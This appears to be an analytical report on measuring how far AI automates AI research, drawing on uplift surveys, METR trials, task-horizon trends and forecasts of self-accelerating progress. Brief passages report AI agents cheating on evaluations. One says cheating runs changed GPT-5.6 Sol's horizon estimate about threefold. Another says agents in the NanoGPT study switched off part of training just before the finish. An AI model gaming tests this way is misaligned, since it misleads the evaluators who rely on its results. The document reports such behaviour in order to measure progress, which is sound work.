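Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains much worse at choosing goals. In one test, Claude has to make a small model's training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These gains depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't predict how much faster real training would run.

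Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour that led nowhere useful. It gave Claude the record up to that moment and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

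The 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the company deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice was poor. On another 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In a typical working day that mixed both kinds of moment, Claude would make the better suggestion more than half the time only if about two thirds or more of the researcher's decisions were poor. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion.

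The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the test used the same moments for every model. It suggests that judgement is improving along with coding, though far more slowly than the speed-ups in the training test have grown.

AI seems to do much better when a task has a clear score. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured success as the fraction of a performance gap closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about \$18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

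Kirgis and colleagues found the opposite on less tidy problems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Measured by code, AI's share of this work was 100%, but the experts accepted none of the results.

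Two case studies are a small sample, and researchers may judge answers that differ from their own too harshly. But measuring AI's share of code or tasks can't replace this kind of test, because here people who knew the subject judged the research as a whole. The results also help explain the high figures from inside the companies, where a person normally chooses the question and discards the bad answers.

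People disagree about how much this missing judgement matters. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could do most of the work that moves the field forward without good taste in research problems, and each person would direct more of that work. But the ten-task example applies here too. Anthropic says that human code review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown, and that its staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Choosing well among those ideas becomes more valuable as they take less work to carry out.

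Some research also matters much more than the rest. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the usual focus on AI replacing researchers at every stage overlooks a possible step change from algorithmic research on pretraining alone. It considers a rapid series of fundamental advances in that area conceivable as soon as 2027, and says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. If pretraining research made up 5% of a company's tasks, automating all of it would raise the share of tasks done by AI by at most five percentage points.

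### An outside look

METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, staff interviews and test scores for unreleased models. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that AI speeds up research there mainly by helping people, and that it could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This is consistent with the index, in which AI leads a quarter of the work and handles none of the measured areas alone.

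The assessment also shows how little outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't retrace how it reached them. Publishing the redacted evidence might not resolve much either, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

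Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations lasting access to monitor the index and the company's other measurements. That would deal with the problem of a company grading itself, but the figures would be comparable with OpenAI's only if both companies used the same definitions.

### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, covering its extent, its effect on the pace of progress and how well people can oversee it. Companies already publish results for some of them, such as tests of models' research skills and misbehaviour. They publish far fewer results for the metrics in the table, which concern how companies use AI and organise their research.

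| Metric | What a company would report | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How researchers use AI for each kind of task, and how much they think it helps | Some results from Anthropic |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as research priorities and training runs | No regular reports known |
| Researcher time | Hours spent on each activity, recorded by tracking software | No company figures known |
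| Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and how widely their performance varies | Mostly outside estimates of headcount |
| Distribution of compute | Compute used for each research activity | OpenAI's growth in coding inference, Anthropic's share for safety work in one week, outside estimates |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Outside estimates |
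| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | No complete list known |

The surveys are the weakest of these indicators. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how the company framed the questions.

Capital share is easy to calculate from two totals in a company's accounts. Chan and colleagues suggest that a rise in it could signal automation, as chips replace people. Salaries made up 41% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, so its capital share was 59%. But if the company had doubled its research compute just to run more experiments, the share would have risen to 74% without AI replacing anyone. To separate the two cases, a company would have to report how much of its compute runs AI researchers and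 how much runs experiments. With that split and total salaries, outsiders could calculate AI labour's share of research spending.

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, capital share and the distribution of compute relatively straightforward for companies to track. Companies therefore probably publish so little of this data more out of secrecy than because it is hard to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would hide differences between companies, which matter because one company could fully automate its research well before the others.

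Measuring how researchers spend their time would take more work and raise privacy concerns, but it comes closest to identifying the task that limits the pace of research. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks at two companies. At one, researchers spend most of their week checking AI's code, and at the other they spend it deciding which experiments to run. Better automated review, which Anthropic already uses on every proposed change to its code, could free the first company's researchers fairly soon. The second company would need AI to acquire the judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked. If its researchers spent less time choosing experiments while its research kept improving, that would be a stronger sign of approaching full automation than any further rise in the share of code that AI writes.

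## How much more productive does AI make researchers?

A company can hand most of its work to AI and still progress only slightly faster, so a forecast also needs the size of the gain, or uplift. Published figures from 2025 and 2026 range from a factor of just below 1 to about 12. Models improved a lot in that time, but some of the spread comes from weak methods, and some from people using "uplift" to mean a speedup on one task, an increase in someone's whole output, or an increase in a laboratory's rate of discovery.

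### From one task to the whole laboratory

Suppose AI lets a researcher write code eight times as fast, and coding used to take half her time. If her projects need the same mix of code and other work as before, a 16-hour project now takes 9 hours (8 of other work and 1 of coding), so her output rises by a factor of 1.8. She can usually do better by changing the mix, for instance by running ten quick analyses instead of thinking hard and running one. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, her output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8.

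A laboratory gains less from AI than its individual researchers do, because discoveries also depend on compute. Kwa (2026) uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to the speed of labour to the power 0.55 and to compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 for every researcher makes the laboratory $2.8^{0.55}$, or about 1.8, times as fast. Doubling its pace through labour alone would take an uplift of about 3.5. If labour's exponent is only a third, roughly its share of research spending, an uplift of 2.8 makes the laboratory 1.4 times as fast.

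A laboratory can sometimes gain more from AI than its average researcher does. AI agents that work without supervision add to the laboratory's discoveries but not to any one person's output. The laboratory could also gain more if AI mainly helps the team that everyone else is waiting for.

### Trials

The best-designed comparison of work with and without AI is also the oldest, a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and forecast how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Because the forecasts came first, the developers' hopes for AI could not bias the forecasts for one group of tasks. Relative to the forecasts, tasks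 took 19% longer when the developers could use AI than without it. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% more productive.

This result is a poor guide to AI researchers' productivity today, because the tools date from early 2025, the participants were software developers rather than AI researchers, and Kwa attributes part of the effect to inexperience with AI. The trial is still useful as a test of whether people can judge their own uplift, and these developers could not tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

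METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its data unreliable because many more developers refused to take part, not wanting to do any work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured gain too small. For example, if half of all developers worked three times as fast with AI and the other half 1.2 times as fast, but the first half stayed away, the trial would measure a speedup of only 1.2 times.

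METR had also cut the pay from \$150 an hour to \$50, which probably changed who took part. Some participants now ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task took. A developer who finished three tasks in an hour by supervising three agents might record an hour for each, and the data would show three hours of work instead of one.

The refusals suggest that AI has become much more useful, but they are weak evidence of how much, since the developers in the first trial also thought that AI was helping them.

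### Asking the researchers

Most recent figures come from surveys instead. In May 2026, METR published a survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise as showing an uplift of 1.4x to 2x. Anthropic's staff gave a median answer of 4x in a March 2026 survey, which the company described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that accompanies a model's release).

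The highest figure comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes 12 as the highest answer, not the average.

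The table shows how much faster a laboratory would work if every researcher had the reported uplift and compute stayed the same.

| Who answered | Reported uplift | Pace if labour's weight is 0.55 | Pace if labour's weight is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers, METR survey | 1.4 to 2 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview | 4 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic staff, Mythos 5 | about 6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
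| Anthropic staff, best internal model | about 12 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI's contribution to its pace was "well short of" a doubling. That fits an uplift of 4 if labour has a weight of a third, but not if the weight is 0.55. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A 12-fold uplift would imply a pace 2.3 times as fast with the lower weight, which is inside that range, and 3.9 times as fast with the higher weight, which is well above it. So either the staff exaggerate, or labour matters less than Greenblatt's rule implies, or too few people use the best model for its full effect to appear in the company's pace.

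METR treats the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain is not equivalent to a company-wide gain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's broader view that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress but are "challenging to interpret".

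#### Why self-reports run high

To report an uplift, a researcher has to estimate how long her recent work would have taken without AI, including work she would never have done by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as making an interactive chart of how a project's tasks depend on each other, or redoing all of a project's statistics just to check one thing. His colleague Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks".

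These tasks can greatly inflate even an honest estimate of uplift. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on ordinary work, which AI makes twice as fast, and 10 hours on extra tasks, which AI makes 20 times as fast. Without AI, the same work would have taken 60 hours plus 200, or 260 hours instead of 40, so she reports an uplift of 6.5. But if the extra tasks are worth only a tenth as much as ordinary work that would take as long without AI, her week's output is worth 80 hours of unaided ordinary work, and her real uplift is 2.

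Survey results also depend on who answers. wunan, a LessWrong contributor, discusses an Anthropic system card in which power users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. A few very high answers can raise a mean this way, and power users probably gain more than their colleagues. METR found further problems in the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including how finely the questions divided up the work. It also cited its own earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

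The 2025 trial gives a rough estimate of the error. Developers took 19% longer with AI, so they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, but they thought they were working at 1.2 times. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. Dividing by the same factor would reduce an uplift of 4 to 2.8, and one of 12 to 8.4. But there is no strong reason to think the factor has stayed the same. Experienced users may judge better, but extras probably make up more of their work than they did in 2025.

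### Working backwards from code

Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from the eightfold rise in the code that each Anthropic contributor merges per day. He assumes that coding took half of their time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. Code output can rise because people code faster or because they spend more time coding, and the split depends on how well code can stand in for other work:

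| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time to other work, so their code output could rise eightfold only if AI made coding extremely fast. In the last row, extra code is so useful that they spend most of their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same output. The coding speed-up differs almost fivefold between these rows, but the researcher's overall uplift hardly changes. Kwa therefore prefers to base estimates on code output rather than coding speed. He also notes that the uplift figures agree so closely partly by coincidence, since the agreement is strongest when output has risen about 7.4-fold.

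The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa says is very uncertain. With an elasticity of 1, increasing that share from 30% to 70% would raise the uplift from 1.9 to 4.3.

Useful output may also have grown less than the amount of code. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If we assume a middle value, that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, the eightfold rise in code shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about 2.

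Code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. Unless AI's code suddenly became much wordier, most of that rise must come from extra functions rather than padding, though some of those functions may be unnecessary. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI help with other work would add to this. For example, a 1.3-fold speed-up in that work would raise his basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

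### How much uplift does each ECI point bring?

At $r = 1$, self-sustaining acceleration requires research effort to rise by about 15% with each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues use the staff survey to make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift at all. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, the gain per point was

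$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably lower.

Other survey answers give very different results. A twofold uplift over the same 16 points is about 4% per point. A 12-fold uplift gives $\ln 12 / 16$, or 15.5%, which just reaches the threshold. But the 16 points only cover the gain up to Opus 4.8, and the model in the October polls is newer and probably better. If it scores 20 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 12-fold uplift is 12% per point, and if it scores 25 points more, 10%. The 12-fold uplift therefore reaches the threshold only if the capability gain was no more than about 16 points.

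The starting point matters less. If uplift began at 0.84, the speed METR measured in its 2025 trial, a rise to 4 is about 10% per point instead of 9%. The fourfold figure also came from staff using Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8, so the 16 points may not match the survey exactly.

A larger problem is that all these figures treat a person's uplift as if it were a gain in research effort, which also depends on experimental compute. The table below corrects for this by giving labour less than the full weight:

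| Uplift over 16 points | Labour only | Labour's weight 0.55 | Labour's weight a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 9% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 12 | 15.5% | 8.5% | 5.2% |

After this correction, even an uplift of 12 falls far short of the 15% threshold. If $r$ were 2, the threshold would drop to 8%, and an uplift of 12 would just reach it at a weight of 0.55. The correction could be too strong if unsupervised agents do a growing share of the research, because a survey of individual productivity would miss their work.

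### Measuring the change instead of the level

An average over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the gain per point, and acceleration now depends on how much the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

A high level of uplift can be misleading, because researchers who already benefit greatly from AI may gain nothing more from a better model. Suppose AI makes researchers at one company ten times as productive, and a new model that scores one point higher leaves them at ten. At another company, the same improvement raises uplift from 1.5 to 1.8. Leaving compute aside, the second company gains about 18% (in log terms) from one point, which is more than the threshold. The first gains nothing, although it still does more research.

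The change is also easier to measure than the level, because some errors cancel. If staff always exaggerate their uplift by a factor of two, the ratio between two models is still right. Reported uplift doubled, from about 6 with Mythos 5 to about 12 with the best internal model. Taken literally, and again leaving compute aside, this doubling would meet the condition if the two models were no more than 4.5 points apart. At a labour weight of a third, the limit would be 1.5 points. The errors may not have cancelled here, since the people with access to the best model could be different from those who answered earlier, and a new model may make people more enthusiastic.

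A trial can measure the change without asking for opinions. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of the benefit of more capable AI, and METR researchers have since piloted a similar trial. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

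This design avoids several of the problems that spoiled METR's earlier follow-up. Nobody has to work without AI, so keen users have less reason to refuse to take part. Everyone does the same task, so participants can't add extras that inflate the result. Because the study measures human time, participants can run several agents at once without distorting the measurement.

If the task represented all of AI research, a speed-up of 1.8 would meet the condition as long as Fable 5 scored less than four ECI points above Opus 4.6. It probably represents much less. If such tasks take up half a researcher's time and labour's weight is 0.55, research effort rises by about 18%, and the two models would have to be within about one point of each other to meet the condition. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 already differ by one point, so the gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is probably larger.

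Making a script faster is also the kind of clearly scored task that AI does best. And the 1.8 ratio depends on how progress slows over time. If participants with Opus 4.6 had almost run out of improvements after five hours, reaching the same result in 4.4 hours would be a much smaller gain than the ratio suggests.

A fuller trial would use several models with known ECI scores and a mix of real research tasks, including some where the hard part is deciding what to try. It would hold experimental compute fixed in one group and raise it in another, to show how much of each person's gain carries over to the team's research. It would also need to last weeks, since people need time to learn what a new model can do. Anthropic's October polls singled out users of its best internal model, which suggests that not everyone there uses it. The company could randomly choose which teams get its next model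 first and compare their results with those of the teams still waiting.

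## What do longer task horizons predict?

A task horizon describes how much AI can do alone, in terms of the time a skilled person would need for the same work, whereas uplift describes how much AI helps a person. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called METR's series of horizons the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin thinks the series is nearly worthless for that purpose.

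A horizon trend can help to date the start of the interval. It has much less to do with how long the interval lasts.

### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Experienced professionals who had not seen the particular problem before attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.

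Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

The formula gives one half when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The exponent $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five means $b$ is about 0.86, and we can then use the curve to calculate horizons at higher success rates.

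*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The table compares the two rules for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week.

| Success rate | Fitted curve with $b = 0.86$ | Constant chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 13 hours |
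| 95% | 1.3 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |

METR has too few tasks to test either rule at 95% or above. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, treats the whole curve as a more complete summary of a model than the 50% point alone.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. How much this matters for research depends on how easily the work can be checked. If a program can tell whether a result is right, a company can run five copies of the model and keep the best answer. With a 50% success rate, at least one copy would succeed 97% of the time if their failures were independent. But copies of one model probably tend to fail on the same tasks. If only an expert can judge the result, wrong answers waste a lot of the expert's time.

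Requiring a higher success rate only delays the date when models can do a given task. The 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, so models can do a task 80% of the time roughly two doublings after they can do it half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* put that delay at 14 months. With a doubling time of four months, it would be eight months. Reaching 99% would take six to eight doublings, or two to two and a half years.

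### How fast horizons are growing

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a task horizon of two seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

METR published a larger update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

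Estimates of the doubling time depend on which years they cover. The table includes the figures in METR (2026), which introduced version 1.1 of the task suite in January, and Anthropic's estimate from June. The last two columns show how long the horizon would take to grow from 40 hours to a month of work (167 hours) or a year of work (2,000 hours) at each pace.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Week to month | Week to year |
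|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 14 months | 38 months |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 9 months | 24 months |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 6 months | 17 months |
| Anthropic, recent trend | about 4 months | 8-fold | 8 months | 23 months |
| Faisal, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 7 months | 20 months |

If models reached the 40-hour mark in September 2026, they would reach a month-long horizon between March and November 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that milestone for between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The faster pace would therefore bring it at least half a year earlier, and perhaps much more.

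*METR Time Horizons* estimates that task horizons have grown tenfold a year since 2024, but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning, and they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large part of their budget. The November figure also works out to about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

### Too few long tasks

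To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the confidence interval for its task horizon is wide, running from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes a METR researcher's warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy". The top of the interval is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The apparent jump from earlier models could therefore be partly measurement noise.

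Small choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks remain unsolved. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that discourages extreme fits. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

Cheating created a bigger uncertainty. METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied about threefold depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, because a run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. A threefold difference equals about six months of progress at the recent pace.

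METR's November update added much longer tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are again estimates. Measuring those times by having two people each attempt 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours of skilled labour, more than six times the hours METR spent on its whole original suite.

These problems affect the level of a horizon more than its trend. If METR's human times are all ten times too long, every model's horizon is ten times too high, but the doubling time is still right. The error would move any forecast date by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in the level. But the trend depends on the choice of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real open-source projects, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days for METR's own tasks over a similar period.

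### What horizon would be long enough?

A forecaster who trusts the trend still has to decide how long a horizon counts as full automation. Suppose a researcher's work consists of 100 one-hour tasks and one 100-hour project. An AI with a ten-hour horizon can do 99% of her tasks, but those take up only half of her hours, and the project it can't do may be the most important part of her work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates what share of working hours goes to tasks longer than any given length, then combines that share with the growth of task horizons. It takes the lengths from 96 METR tasks with measured human times and compares them with a dataset that covers many professions but nothing close to AI research. Records of how long real research projects take inside an AI company would be a better basis for the calculation.

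The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project developed after *AI 2027*, extrapolates METR's trend to the horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding. Until AI reaches that point, the model assumes that partial automation speeds up research by an amount based partly on estimates of how much AI already speeds up coding. After that point, the pace depends on factors such as how well AI chooses experiments, how much compute is available for them and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The horizon therefore mainly affects when this later phase starts. A simplified version of the model by a METR researcher forecasts the date of near-full automation.

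The AI Futures Model also allows each doubling of the horizon to take less progress than the one before. This makes sense because an AI that handled long projects as reliably as short ones would have no 50% point, so its horizon would be infinite. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. It would reach a year after about 18 months, compared with 23 if every doubling took four months.

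Measurements can hardly distinguish these two cases yet. After three more doublings, the next doubling would take 2.9 months in one case and 4 months in the other, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's task horizon alone.

The original *AI 2027* scenario already looks too fast when judged by task horizons. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the scenario had AI completing tasks that take months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's latest figure is about a working week, which is about three doublings short of two months and puts the scenario roughly a year ahead. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, though Naam notes that its recent updates still project a singularity fairly soon.

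### What the slope says about the interval

To connect horizons to the length of the interval, a forecaster has to separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the growth rate of the horizon as

$$g_h = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute, $g_A$ that of algorithmic efficiency, and $\gamma$ the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. Suppose that compute and efficiency both triple every year and the horizon doubles every seven months. Each then accounts for half of the trend. If the stock of chips stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would double only every 14 months.

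Full automation would make algorithms improve faster. With Forethought's median speed-up of eight times, the doubling time falls from 14 months to about seven weeks. Forethought's range of 2 to 32 times gives doubling times from seven months down to 13 days. The same trend before full automation is therefore compatible with either a long or a short interval between full automation and superhuman systems. Starting from the more recent four-month doubling time would cut all these doubling times by a bit less than half, but the longest would still be 16 times the shortest.

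The interval also lasts until AI surpasses people, and METR can't time a person on a task no person can do. Horizons therefore become a poor measure of progress soon after the interval begins.

#### If compute slows down

Whitfill and colleagues used the equation mainly to ask what would happen to the trend if companies could no longer expand their compute so quickly. They assumed that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

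OpenAI's spending plans imply slower growth in compute after about 2028. If growth slows this way, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. The slowdown would delay a one-month horizon at 80% success by seven years, because more of the progress towards it would have to happen after growth slows.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same and only compute changes. Horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. This is modest support, because the line flattened somewhat at the highest compute and most of the horizons came from benchmarks other than METR's tasks.

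The model assumes that more AI researchers would not help at all, which rules out a software-only explosion. It is therefore useful for forecasting a world where the software loop stays weak, but it can't provide evidence that the loop is weak.

Growth in compute explains recent growth in task horizons less well. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Horizons now grow eight- to tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the world's stock of AI chips. Unless the leading companies' research compute is growing far faster than that stock, something else is contributing. The other cause could be the shift towards reinforcement learning, a change in METR's tasks, or help from AI itself. Only help from AI would suggest that AI research had begun to speed itself up, and the three can't be told apart from the horizon data alone.

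### Tests closer to AI research

A task horizon also leaves out cost. A model can succeed at an eight-hour task by using computing time that costs more than a person's wages for eight hours. METR's expenditure horizon, introduced in July 2026 with the NanoGPT study, is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only on smaller budgets.

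The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to \$10,000 per run for agents and computing. The models started from training code that volunteers had already sped up more than twentyfold. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from \$0 to \$3,300.

At METR's assumed wage of \$150 an hour, \$3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. That is close to the task horizons of models from the first half of 2026, so the two measures may differ less than the small gains suggest. But METR estimates that people have put about \$250,000 of work into the project. The best expenditure horizon would have to double more than six times to reach that amount.

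The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were usable in principle but described most as adjustments to settings. Some agents also cheated, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish. METR had not tested the models released that summer, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and it based its price for human work on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates. The method is useful mainly because METR can repeat it. If the crossing point moves to a higher budget with newer models, full automation is getting closer. If those models' gains also no longer shrink faster than people's as budgets rise, that would be evidence for a shorter interval.

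Claude improved much faster on Anthropic's training-code test, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a person would need to match the latest 52-fold speed-up, so the result can't be converted into a horizon. The test also starts from inefficient code, whereas the NanoGPT agents had to improve code where people had already found most of the easy gains. This is probably the main reason the results look so different, and frontier training code is presumably more like the NanoGPT code.

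Anthropic also cites CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Reproducing results is necessary for research, but in this benchmark someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

OpenAI's self-improvement index measures how well a model fixes research systems, optimises low-level code and training recipes, runs machine-learning experiments and helps improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula for combining them, so a score of 57.9% does not mean that the model passes 57.9% of the tasks or that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to full automation.

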